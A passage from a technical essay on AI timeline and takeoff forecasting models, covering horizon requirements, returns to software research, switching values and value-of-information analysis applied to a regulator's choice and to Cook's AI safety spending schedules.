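### How long a horizon is enough?

Opinions about the required horizon range from weeks to more than a century. Kwa thought horizons of three years and 125 years were both far longer than AI would need to automate enough coding that experiments and research taste became the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years, which was partly why he had chosen a lower figure. One reader defended long requirements as a way to allow for tacit knowledge, the unwritten understanding that staff build up on the job but don't need for short, self-contained tests.

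The disagreement is hard to resolve because the measure becomes vague at horizons this long. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the project with no feedback at all. These abilities are very different, and METR's tasks are far too short to distinguish them. The developers get around this by imagining an extended version of METR's suite, which no one has built.

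In the first-quarter update of 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one and moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings. If the first doubling takes five months, this brings the toy model's forecast forward by eight months with exponential growth and by about four with g at 0.1. The lower requirement therefore probably explains less than half of the change in his median.

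### What controls takeoff after the automated coder

The horizon inputs hardly affect takeoff, except by changing when it starts. Kwa noticed that raising the growth factor from 0.9 to 1 lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to over four. Lifland tested whether the later starting date was responsible by producing nearly the same date in two ways:

| Changed input | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
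|---|---|---|
| Growth factor raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |

Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases. Lifland attributes this to slower compute growth by 2040, which gives AI companies less help from new chips during takeoff. He noted that a later start might also change how efficiently AI does coding tasks, and the test doesn't separate that effect from compute growth. Holding an intermediate result fixed in this way takes little effort, and a standard tornado diagram doesn't do it.

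The leading input for takeoff is the speed at which research taste improves, because it can determine whether progress sustains itself. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β the rate at which software improvements get harder to find. If taste is the only thing improving, software efficiency has to double 1/m times for taste to double once. By then research is twice as productive, but each further improvement is 2^(β/m) times as hard, so

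length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's December 2025 medians, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248, so each doubling took about 20 per cent longer than the last. The value of m is proportional to the growth of research taste, which Lifland put at 2.1 and Kokotajlo at 3. Changing only that input to Kokotajlo's value makes each doubling about 7 per cent shorter than the last, so progress accelerates instead of slowing. Progress accelerated in 38 per cent of Lifland's simulation runs, and many of the others still reached superintelligence fairly quickly because compute kept growing.

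### Kwa's model without horizons

Kwa's model removes the inputs that produce these large swings. It links research, software efficiency and automation through two equations:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f = σ(v × log(C × S / E))

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the model divides L by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to research. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation beyond that point. f approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, and the model has no equivalent of an infinite horizon.

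Kwa drew the uncertain inputs from triangular distributions, in which probability rises in a straight line from zero at the lowest value to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at the highest. A symmetric triangular distribution has half the variance of a flat one with the same endpoints, so extreme values are less likely than in the toy model.

The median date for 99 per cent automation was in 2032. Kwa's curves showed that slow automation and steep diminishing returns delay it most. Automation speed has a large effect because the range for 1/v is wide. METR's note gives it as 1.5 to 4.2, based on educated guesses. Going from 50 to 99 per cent automation takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute at the low end of that range and about a 240-million-fold increase at the high end. If effective compute kept growing at Kwa's starting rate of 13-fold a year, these increases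 would take 2.7 and 7.5 years.

Diminishing returns matter because software improves so much along the way. Kwa's range for β runs from 0.3 to 1. Once S has grown a thousandfold, further improvements are about eight times as hard if β is 0.3 and a thousand times as hard if it is 1. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034.

The labour share, α/(α + ζ), has little effect, even though Kwa varied it from 0.12 to 0.35. It controls how much research depends on workers rather than chips, but both inputs grow at similar speeds, so shifting weight between them changes little. Suppose compute grows 2.6-fold a year, staff numbers double every year, and automation rises from 50 to 90 per cent over three years. Labour per remaining task then grows about 3.4-fold a year. With α + ζ at 0.9, research effort grows 2.4-fold a year at the lowest labour share and 2.6-fold at the highest.

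This result depends on the assumed growth of compute. If compute stopped growing and everything else in the example stayed the same, research effort would grow by 14 per cent a year at the lowest labour share and 47 per cent at the highest. Kwa gave compute and staff one future path each, with growth slowing after 2029, so the ranking can't measure how much these paths matter or how they interact with the labour share.

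He also set present software progress at fivefold a year, without a range, although he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties about timelines. The other is how effective compute translates into automation, which appears in the ranking as v. Lifland found the model implausibly confident that 99 per cent automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. Giving ranges to compute growth and present software progress would be one way to reflect that uncertainty, and might change which inputs rank first.

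## Switching values and break-even points

A switching value is the input value at which a conclusion stops being true. To find it, an analyst starts from the conclusion, solves for that value, and then asks whether the input's real value could lie on the other side. The methods described so far work in the opposite direction, starting from a range or distribution for each input and ending with a spread of dates.

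British officials do this when they propose public spending. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising such proposals, defines a switching value as the value of a key variable at which an option stops representing value for money. Officials should calculate switching values for at least their preferred option. The procedure has three steps:

1. State the conclusion precisely enough to write it as an equation.
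2. Hold the other inputs at their baselines and solve for the value of one input that overturns the conclusion.
3. Judge how plausible that value is, using past evidence if there is any.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with benefits of £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £0.96 million. The net benefit falls to zero when the investment reaches £2.58 million, 29 per cent over budget. Equipment costs would have to be about two and a half times the forecast to have the same effect.

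Whether 29 per cent is a safe margin depends on the third step. The Treasury suggests adding up to 66 per cent to early cost estimates for non-standard civil engineering, because such estimates tend to be too low. If the invented project were non-standard civil engineering, its costs could easily rise to the switching value.

### The toy model's boundary

Take the conclusion that the milestone arrives within 36 months. At the toy model's baseline it arrives in month 35, so the conclusion only just holds:

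| Input | Baseline | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| d, months per doubling | 5 | 5.14 |
| n, doublings needed | 7 | 7.2 |
| g, change per doubling | 0 | −0.009 |

A 3 per cent increase in either d or n is enough to overturn the conclusion. So is a trend in which each doubling takes about 1 per cent longer than the last. Neither switching value is implausible, because nearly half of the range for d lies above 5.14 and nearly half of the range for n lies above 7.2.

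Each figure in the table assumes that the other inputs stay at their baselines. If n and d can both change, the switching value becomes a curve, n × d = 36. Six doublings of six months and nine doublings of four months both lie on this curve. With n at 7.1 and d at 5.1, neither input has reached its own switching value, but the wait is 36.2 months.

### From a date to a decision

Suppose a regulator has to choose between two plans now. The early plan works best if the milestone comes within 36 months, and the late plan works best if it comes afterwards. In arbitrary units, the payoffs are:

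| | Within 36 months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 10 | 2 |
| Late plan | 3 | 8 |

If p is the probability of arrival within 36 months, the early plan has the higher average payoff when

10p + 2(1 − p) > 3p + 8(1 − p)

This simplifies to 13p > 6, so the switching value of p is 6/13, or about 46 per cent. With the original ranges for n and d, p is 58 per cent. The early plan then averages 6.6 and the late plan 5.1.

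The decision is less sensitive to longer waits than the forecast is. A 3 per cent increase pushes the baseline wait past 36 months, but every wait in the simulation would have to be 12 per cent longer before the late plan became the better choice.

The switching values of the inputs change too. If the regulator knew d exactly but not n, the choice would switch at a d of 5.32 months rather than 5.14. At 5.14 the milestone still has an even chance of arriving in time, which is enough to justify the early plan. If the regulator knew n but not d, the choice would switch at an n of 7.43 doublings.

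Payoffs also have switching values. With p at 58 per cent, the early plan remains better until its payoff falls from 10 to about 7.3. The Treasury recommends this kind of calculation for benefits that officials can't price. The officials work out how much the benefit would have to be worth for the project to break even, then say whether that is likely.

### Late dates in Kwa's model

Kwa argues that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and strongly diminishing returns, and this argument relies on a switching value. According to METR's note, slow automation pushes the median date for 99 per cent automation into 2036 only if 1/v is greater than 3.6. At that value, efficiency has to improve 37-fold to raise automation from 50 to 73 per cent. Raising β to 0.9 by itself moves the median only to 2034.

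Kwa's triangular distribution for 1/v runs from 1.5 to 4.2. If it is symmetric, about 10 per cent of the probability lies above 3.6. The note adds that David Rein, another researcher, would use a range of 2.1 to 4.2. On the same assumption, that raises the probability above 3.6 to 16 per cent.

The value of 3.6 also applies only to the median date. Some runs with faster automation finish after 2036 because other inputs, such as β, are unfavourable. The switching value therefore can't give the probability of a date after 2036.

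### When software progress sustains itself

Takeoff models have a break-even point of their own, which separates progress that accelerates by itself from progress that slows down. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive it for the case in which AI does all AI research. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, so they assume that research labour is proportional to software efficiency, S. If nothing else limits research, then

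growth rate of S = c × S^λ / S^β = c × S^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, and λ and β stand for the parallelisation penalty and diminishing returns, as before. As software improves, its growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller.

The returns parameter r is the ratio λ/β, so its threshold is 1. At 1, growth is exponential. Progress accelerates while r is above 1, although physical limits must eventually bring r down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Its threshold is also 1, but other values of the two aren't comparable. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3.

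The developers of the AI Futures Model express the threshold as a ratio, b, which is the time research speed takes to double divided by the time its previous doubling took:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, b is 1, and b falls as r rises. The toy model's equivalent of b is 1 − g. The takeoff model behind AI 2027 used values of r that correspond to a b between 0.64 and 0.78.

In the AI Futures Model, b covers improvements in research taste alone. With Lifland's inputs, the median run has a b of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The value of b is below 1 in 38 per cent of runs and below 0.7 in 17 per cent.

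### Estimates of r

Most estimates of r compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured effort by the number of published papers in each field. Tadepalli used staff growth at AI companies and lists several earlier estimates beside his own. They include one from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and one for computer chess from the research behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*:

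| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Four of the five intervals include 1, as does Ho and Whitfill's interval for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71. Tadepalli's central estimate is also very close to its switching value. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, and r would fall to 1 if efficiency grew by 0.86 instead. That is a correction of 7 per cent, far smaller than the differences between published estimates.

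The largest doubt is whether research can speed up without more compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two necessary conditions for an explosion: labour must be able to substitute for compute, and AI must improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. If research can't speed up without more compute, r has no switching value, because no value of r is high enough to produce an explosion.

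In a milder case, doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort, and doubling labour alone gives part of that gain. Ho and Whitfill model this by multiplying r by labour's share of research spending. They put compute's share at about two-thirds, so every estimate of r falls to about a third of its original value, and all their central estimates are below 1.

This share also has a switching value. With an r of 1.89 for language models, progress accelerates only if compute accounts for less than 47 per cent of research spending. Ho and Whitfill's range for the share, 59 to 75 per cent, is entirely above that value. At the top of the interval for r, 3.21, the switching value rises to 69 per cent, which is inside their range. An explosion therefore remains possible if r is high and the compute share is low.

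The data could bias r in either direction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most measured software progress may come from better data, and much of the gain from a few methods that work best in large training runs. If so, progress with a fixed stock of chips would be slower than past figures imply. But Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including these would raise r. Ho and Whitfill add that counting researchers outside the leading companies, whose numbers probably grew more slowly, would raise it too.

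### Just above and just below the threshold

The threshold at b = 1 determines what happens in the long run, but it may matter little over the period a decision-maker cares about. Ten doublings take 9.6 times as long as the first if b is 0.99, 10.5 times as long if b is 1.01, and only 3.2 times as long if b is 0.7. Lowering b from 0.99 to 0.7 therefore changes the total time far more than crossing the threshold from 0.99 to 1.01 does.

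Growth can also accelerate at different speeds for the same r. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, its growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, but Ord and Tadepalli's equations cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months.

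Ord shows that an r above 1 doesn't guarantee infinite growth in finite time either. Such growth is impossible if each round of improvement takes some fixed minimum time, such as the length of a training run, however large the gain from each round.

Growing compute makes b = 1 an even less exact threshold for a fast takeoff. In Lifland's results, 26 per cent of runs go from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 per cent within three. The feedback loop is self-sustaining (b below 1) in 38 per cent of runs, so some runs with a self-sustaining loop must take more than a year, and some without one must finish within three. Someone preparing for a one-year takeoff therefore needs the switching value for that outcome rather than b = 1.

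### Using switching values with contested inputs

A switching value is most useful when people disagree about an input's distribution. One adviser might give the milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 36 months and another a 90 per cent chance. Both figures are above the switching value of 46 per cent, so both advisers should recommend the early plan, and they don't need to settle their disagreement. The calculation takes few model runs, and readers can compare the result with their own beliefs instead of accepting the modeller's.

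The main weakness of break-even analysis is that several inputs can change together. In Tadepalli's simulations, the median returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 2.01 for capability, so checking his two conditions separately at their medians would suggest that an explosion occurs. But both conditions hold in only 49 per cent of simulations, and the smaller of the two returns in each simulation has a median of 0.99. When several conditions must all hold, the analyst still needs a joint distribution to work out how often they do.

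Correlations can also change how plausible it is that a parameter lies beyond its switching value. In the AI Futures Model, b is below about 0.7 in 17 per cent of all runs, but in 35 per cent of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. A planner preparing for an early arrival should use the higher figure.

The third step is also the easiest to get wrong, because an analyst who likes a conclusion can call the values that overturn it implausible. Kwa writes that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means something like slower growth of compute and staff from around 2030, with no new breakthroughs or useful ways to spend resources. This could happen, and excluding it removes many of the cases in which the conclusion would fail.

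The Treasury's answer to such optimism is to adjust estimates by the average error in similar past projects. AI forecasters have few past cases to use, but they can write down a plausible range for each input before calculating its switching value, or ask someone who disagrees with them to supply the range.

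## Computing the value of perfect and partial information

A switching value shows which beliefs would change a decision, but not how much someone should pay to find out whether those beliefs are true. Information is valuable when it leads a decision-maker to choose a better option than they would have otherwise. Its value is the resulting increase in expected payoff.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, show how to value a study before anyone carries it out. For each result the study might give, the analyst finds the best option and its expected payoff. The analyst then averages these payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result, and compares the average with the payoff the decision-maker could expect without the study. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) considers what he called clairvoyance, the extreme case in which the decision-maker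 learns the true value of an uncertain quantity before choosing.

Let U(a, X) be the payoff of option a when the inputs have the values X. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning every input:

EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, X)] − maxₐ E[U(a, X)]

In the first term, the decision-maker learns X and then picks the best option. In the second, they have to pick the option that is best on average. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning only one input, Xᵢ:

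EVPPI(Xᵢ) = E[maxₐ E[U(a, X) | Xᵢ]] − maxₐ E[U(a, X)]

The same formula works for a group of inputs. Neither quantity can be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the information and keep the original option. Learning that g is −0.1 made the toy forecast less certain, but it couldn't lower the expected payoff for someone using the forecast.

### The regulator's decision

In the previous section's example, the regulator's early plan has a value of 10 if the milestone comes within 36 months and 2 if it comes later, while the late plan has values of 3 and 8. With a 58 per cent chance that the milestone comes within 36 months, the early plan is worth 6.65 on average and the late plan 5.10.

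A regulator who knew both n and d would always pick the right plan and receive 10 or 8, which averages 9.16. The EVPI is therefore about 2.52. It comes entirely from the 42 per cent of cases in which the milestone arrives after month 36, where switching to the late plan gains 6.

A regulator who learns only one input switches to the late plan at the values already found, an n above 7.43 or a d above 5.32 months. Each value in the table is the chance of a changed plan multiplied by the average gain when the plan changes:

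| What the regulator learns | Chance that the plan changes | Average gain if it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, doublings needed | 43% | 2.2 | 0.95 |
| d, months per doubling | 42% | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| Both | 42% | 6 | 2.52 |

All three kinds of information change the plan about equally often, but learning both inputs is worth more than twice as much as learning either one. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticise sensitivity measures based only on the probability that a decision will change. The gain from changing is often small, so these measures can greatly exaggerate a decision's sensitivity.

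The values of learning n alone and d alone add up to only 1.76, because knowing one input often leaves it unclear which plan is right. Suppose the regulator learns that n is 8 and switches to the late plan. There is still a 38 per cent chance that d is below 4.5, in which case the milestone will arrive within 36 months and the late plan will be wrong. Learning d as well would prevent that mistake. Once the regulator knows n, learning d is worth 1.56 on average, nearly twice its value alone.

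Information can also overlap. If n and d always rose and fell together, learning either would reveal the other. Each would then be worth the full EVPI (2.90 in that case), and learning the second would add nothing. A funder considering two studies therefore needs to know the value of the pair as well as the value of each.

### When variance and value disagree

With these payoffs, n accounts for 38 per cent of the EVPI and d for 32 per cent. These shares are close to the first-order Sobol indices for arrival by month 36, which are 0.36 and 0.31. The resemblance disappears if the payoffs change. Suppose the regulator can correct some of the damage from acting too soon, so that the early plan pays more when the milestone comes late:

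| Early plan's payoff if the milestone comes late | EVPI | Value of n | Value of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 6.5 | 0.63 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When this payoff reaches 8, the early plan is never worse than the late one, so no information about the date can improve the choice. The Sobol indices are the same in every row because the forecast hasn't changed.

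At a payoff of 6.5, d still accounts for 45 per cent of the variance in the wait, but learning d alone is worthless because it would not change the choice of plan. The late plan is better only if the milestone has less than an 18 per cent chance of arriving in time, and even at the slowest pace, seven months per doubling, that chance is 19 per cent. Learning n and d together could still be worth 0.63.

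Information about an input that has no effect on the date can also be valuable. Suppose the original payoffs apply, except that nobody knows how well companies would comply with the early plan. If the milestone comes in time, the plan's payoff is equally likely to be 15, with good compliance, or 5, with poor compliance. The average is still 10, so the early plan remains the better choice without more information. With poor compliance, however, it would be worth 3.74, less than the late plan's 5.10. Learning about compliance is therefore worth 0.68, almost as much as learning d, although compliance has a Sobol index of zero for the date.

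In the earlier example where progress has a one in ten chance of stopping for good, stopping had a far higher Sobol index than n, but learning n is worth more to the regulator (1.13) than learning whether progress will stop (0.60). The simulation's cut-off date changed the Sobol indices, but it doesn't affect these values as long as it comes after month 36, because the payoffs depend only on whether the milestone arrives by then.

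Oakley (2009) notes in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models* that uncertainty about an output, measured by its variance, may not match uncertainty about the best decision. The two do match when a forecaster has to publish a single number and is penalised by the squared error. The best number to publish is then the mean, and the expected penalty is the variance. According to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, the EVPPI of an input is in this case the variance that the input explains. Dividing this by the total variance gives the first-order Sobol index. These indices therefore rank inputs by their value to someone whose only aim is to reduce squared error.

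Switching values can also make an input look important when learning it would add little. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, re-examined a published analysis of the choice between treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment, surgery followed by radiation, offered 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysis had judged the choice sensitive to five inputs, mostly by looking for values at which another treatment became better. Felli and Hazen assigned distributions based on the ranges and comments in the original paper and found that learning any one of the five would add less than 1.3 weeks. Learning every input would add about six weeks.

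The most valuable single input was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which wasn't one of the five. Felli and Hazen don't list it among the inputs the original analysis tested, so its absence from the five is weak evidence that threshold analysis misses important inputs. The low value of information for the five is better evidence that threshold analysis can exaggerate an input's importance.

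### Nested simulation and its bias

EVPI is easy to calculate from saved Monte Carlo runs. The analyst takes the payoff of the better plan in each run, averages these payoffs, and subtracts the average payoff of the plan that is better on average. With 10,000 runs of the toy model, the random error in the result is about 0.03.

EVPPI is harder to compute because it has an average inside the maximum. The standard method uses two loops. The outer loop draws a value for the input of interest, such as n. The inner loop holds that value fixed, draws the other inputs many times, runs the model on each draw and finds the plan with the highest average payoff. The analyst then averages these highest payoffs over the outer draws and subtracts the payoff the regulator could expect without the information.

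Oakley, Brennan and colleagues (2010) prove in *Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations* that the nested Monte Carlo method overestimates EVPPI on average. With only a few inner runs, a plan can look best by chance, which inflates the estimated benefit of the information. Only more inner runs reduce this bias; adding outer draws doesn't help because each one repeats it.

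The bias can be large. Learning an input that has no effect on the toy decision is worth zero, but with one inner run per outer draw, the method estimates its value at 2.52 on average. That is the full EVPI, because the method always picks the best plan for that single run. The average estimate falls to 0.28 with 10 inner runs and to about 0.002 with 100.

In a medical example from Oakley and colleagues, using 10 inner runs more than doubled the estimated value of an input, while using 500 left a bias of under 2 per cent. They also examined a multiple sclerosis model that took seven seconds per run. With 10,000 draws in each loop, valuing one of its 128 inputs would take 22.2 years. The AI Futures Model takes about a second per run, so 1,000 draws in each loop would take 12 days for each input, or just over a year for all 33.

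*Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (Goda, 2016) describes estimators that remove the bias by combining inner loops of different sizes. These estimators still require new model runs for each input or group of inputs.

### A regression on saved runs

Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, avoid the inner loop altogether. They treat the payoff in each saved run as the average payoff for that value of the input plus random noise from the other inputs. Fitting a curve through the noisy payoffs recovers the average. With two plans, the steps are:

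1. For each saved run, record the input of interest and the difference between the two plans' payoffs.
2. Fit a flexible curve that predicts this difference from the input.
3. Read the curve's value for each run, replace negative values with zero, and take the average.
4. Subtract the average of the curve itself, or zero if that average is negative.

In the toy decision, the difference is the late plan's payoff minus the early plan's. It is −7 if the milestone arrives within 36 months and 6 if it doesn't. A crude version of the method sorts the runs by n, divides them into six bins and uses the average difference in each bin instead of a curve:

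| n | Chance of arrival in time | Average advantage of the late plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 100% | −7.0 |
| 5 to 6 | 89% | −5.5 |
| 6 to 7 | 64% | −2.3 |
| 7 to 8 | 45% | 0.1 |
| 8 to 9 | 31% | 2.0 |
| 9 to 10 | 20% | 3.4 |

The late plan is better in the last three bins. Replacing the negative averages with zero and averaging the six results gives 0.92, compared with the true value of 0.95. The average of the six original differences is negative, so the fourth step subtracts nothing. A smooth curve would come closer because it can place the change of plan at 7.43 instead of at the edge of a bin.

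Strong and colleagues tested the method on two health models. With 10,000 saved runs, it was about as accurate as nested simulation with ten million. One version, which adds up a separate smooth curve for each input in the group, took about a second. It can also include interactions, but the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of interacting inputs. For larger groups, they recommend Gaussian process regression, a more flexible method that took about three minutes. The free software described in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* automatically switches to Gaussian process regression for groups of five or more inputs.

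The method also suits simulations like Davidson's, in which some inputs are correlated and the code rejects impossible combinations. A nested simulation would have to draw the other inputs from the correct conditional distribution for each fixed value, which can be difficult. The regression needs only the saved runs, which already reflect the correlations. Davidson's simulation has as many runs as Strong and colleagues used, so anyone with the inputs and dates from those runs could assign payoffs to the dates and estimate EVPPI without running the model again.

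### Studies that can be wrong

No real study reveals an input exactly. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from seeing a study's result, D, before deciding:

EVSI = E[maxₐ E[U(a, X) | D]] − maxₐ E[U(a, X)]

Suppose a study reports only whether n is above or below 7. A report of "below" never changes the regulator's plan. A report of "above" changes it if the chance of arrival in time then falls below the switching value of 46 per cent. The value of the study depends on how often its report is correct:

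| Accuracy | Chance of arrival in time after a report of "above" | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 37% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 42% | 0.24 |
| 70% | 48% | 0 |

A perfectly accurate answer to this yes-or-no question is worth almost as much as knowing n exactly. A study that is 80 per cent accurate is worth only about a quarter as much as a perfectly accurate one. At 70 per cent accuracy, the study still improves the forecast, but it is worthless to the regulator, who would choose the early plan whatever the result.

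For a complex model, EVSI is even harder to compute than EVPPI, because the analyst has to simulate possible study results and update the forecast for each one. *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information* (Strong, Brennan and Oakley, 2013) reports that these difficulties had limited the method to a small number of published examples. Regression helps here too. The analyst simulates the study's result for each saved run, then fits the curve using that result in place of the input.

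A study is worth funding if its EVSI is greater than its cost. If one unit of payoff is worth £1 million, the study with 80 per cent accuracy is worth up to £240,000. Improving its accuracy to 90 per cent is worth another £340,000. EVPPI gives a quicker first test because it is an upper limit on the gain from studying an input, as *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) explains. If perfect knowledge of n were worth less than the cost of a study, no study of n alone could justify that cost.

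Waiting for a study can reduce its net value. Suppose the regulator must delay the early plan until the study is finished, which lowers the plan's payoff from 10 to 9.5 if the milestone comes in time. If the study is 80 per cent accurate, the delay reduces the expected payoff by 0.18 and leaves a net gain of only 0.06, before paying for the research. This matters for AI forecasts because a study of the pace of progress may take a large part of the remaining time.

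### What a forecast leaves out

Raiffa and Schlaifer list what a decision problem must contain: the available options, the possible states of the world, the studies under consideration, their possible results, the value of each outcome, and the probabilities. An AI timeline model normally supplies only the states, in the form of dates, and their probabilities, so the decision-maker has to provide the rest.

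Adding a better option can reduce the value of information. Suppose the regulator thinks of a flexible plan that yields 8 no matter when the milestone arrives. The EVPI falls from 2.52 to 1.16, because the regulator can now do fairly well without knowing the date. An analyst who overlooks this plan will overestimate the value of research. Raiffa and Schlaifer accept that choosing which options to analyse is a matter of intuition.

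Only the differences in payoff between plans affect the value of information, so the regulator needs just two figures: the loss from choosing the late plan when the milestone comes early (7) and the loss from choosing the early plan when it comes late (6). The ratio of these losses is enough to rank the inputs. Comparing the value of a study with its cost requires both in the same unit, which is much harder when one of the losses is an AI catastrophe.

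The value of information depends on the decision-maker's options and beliefs. A regulator, an AI company and a charity that funds safety research differ in both, so the same input may be worth a lot to one and nothing to another. The previous section's two advisers both recommended the early plan, but the EVPI is 3 for the one who gave the milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time and 0.6 for the one who gave it 90 per cent. They therefore disagree by a factor of five about how much the regulator should be willing to pay to learn the date.

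## Value-of-information studies of AI timelines and AI risk

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a charity that funds AI safety work would gain from better knowledge of when AGI will arrive. The date matters because a charity that spends too slowly may still have much of its money when AGI arrives, while spending too fast gives up investment returns that could have paid for more work later.

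### Cook's spending schedules

The funder's options are schedules that set how much to spend each year on research and on influence, meaning the ability to get safety ideas put into practice. The payoff, or utility, is the probability that AGI goes well, discounted so that success in later years counts for less. Cook compared two forecasts. The short one has a median of 2027, and the medium one, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus, has a median of 2039. He found the best schedule for each forecast and then calculated how well it would do under the other:

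| Schedule | Utility if short timelines are right | Utility if medium timelines are right |
|---|---|---|
| Best for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who moves from certainty in medium timelines to certainty in short ones, and changes schedule, raises utility from 0.178 to 0.213, or by 20 per cent. The opposite move raises it from 0.127 to 0.172, or by 35 per cent. Cook's summary instead gives 40 per cent for the move to short timelines and 20 per cent for the move to medium ones. He probably swapped the two directions there, because he also writes in the discussion that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines gain the most.

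Investment growth helps explain why that mistake costs more. At 10 per cent a year, money invested in 2022 grows 1.6-fold by 2027 and fivefold by 2039. A funder who spends early and then finds that AGI is far off has given up most of that growth.

A second version of the model replaces money with a team's capacity, such as its staff and skills. In each period the team either builds capacity or "crunches", which uses up capacity to do direct work. In this version, the move to short timelines gains 18 per cent and the move to medium ones 45 per cent. Cook attributes the larger gain partly to higher returns on saving. He adds that some crunch work also builds skills, which would make a mistaken rush less harmful.

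### Why small changes in belief matter little

Let p be the funder's credence in short timelines, meaning the probability the funder gives them. As p changes, the best schedule changes too. Near the best schedule, though, a small error costs very little, for the same reason that the ground is almost flat near the top of a rounded hill. The gain from re-planning therefore grows roughly with the square of the change in credence. A full move from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, gains about 0.04 in the table, so

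gain from re-planning ≈ 0.04 × (change in p)²

A change of 10 percentage points then gains 0.0004, or about 0.2 per cent of total utility, and a change from 40 to 60 per cent gains less than 1 per cent. This matches Cook's finding that changes under 10 points bring little or no benefit. The rule is only approximate, because in his money model a small rise in p sometimes shifts the best schedule sharply towards early spending.

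The gains of 20 and 35 per cent apply only to a funder who turns out to have been wrong, so they aren't EVPIs. Someone who is 95 per cent confident in short timelines expects a one in 20 chance of gaining 0.045, which is worth about 1 per cent of their utility. Perfect information is worth more to a funder who is undecided. With p at 50 per cent, the better of the two schedules gives 0.175 on average, and knowing the right forecast would give 0.1925, or 10 per cent more. Even without that knowledge, a compromise schedule would do better than either of the two, so 10 per cent is an upper limit. The squared rule gives a true figure of 5 or 6 per cent.

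Real research would be worth even less. Cook suggests writing down how one's credence might change. For example, someone at 60 per cent might have a one in four chance of staying there, a one in four chance of falling to 20 per cent, and an even chance of rising to 80. If the choice is between the two schedules in the table, only the fall to 20 per cent changes the plan, and the research is worth about 0.007, or 4 per cent of utility.

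### What Cook's result depends on

Cook describes his parameter values as guesses. One of the most important parameters is how hard it is to make AGI go well. His easy, medium and hard settings give a 25, 10 and 4 per cent chance of success if AGI arrives immediately, and the table above uses the medium setting. The gains are largest in the hard setting for a funder wrongly convinced of short timelines, and smallest in the easy setting, where any reasonable schedule does well. Cook didn't calculate the value of learning how difficult the problem is, so his study can't show whether timelines are the best thing for a funder to investigate.

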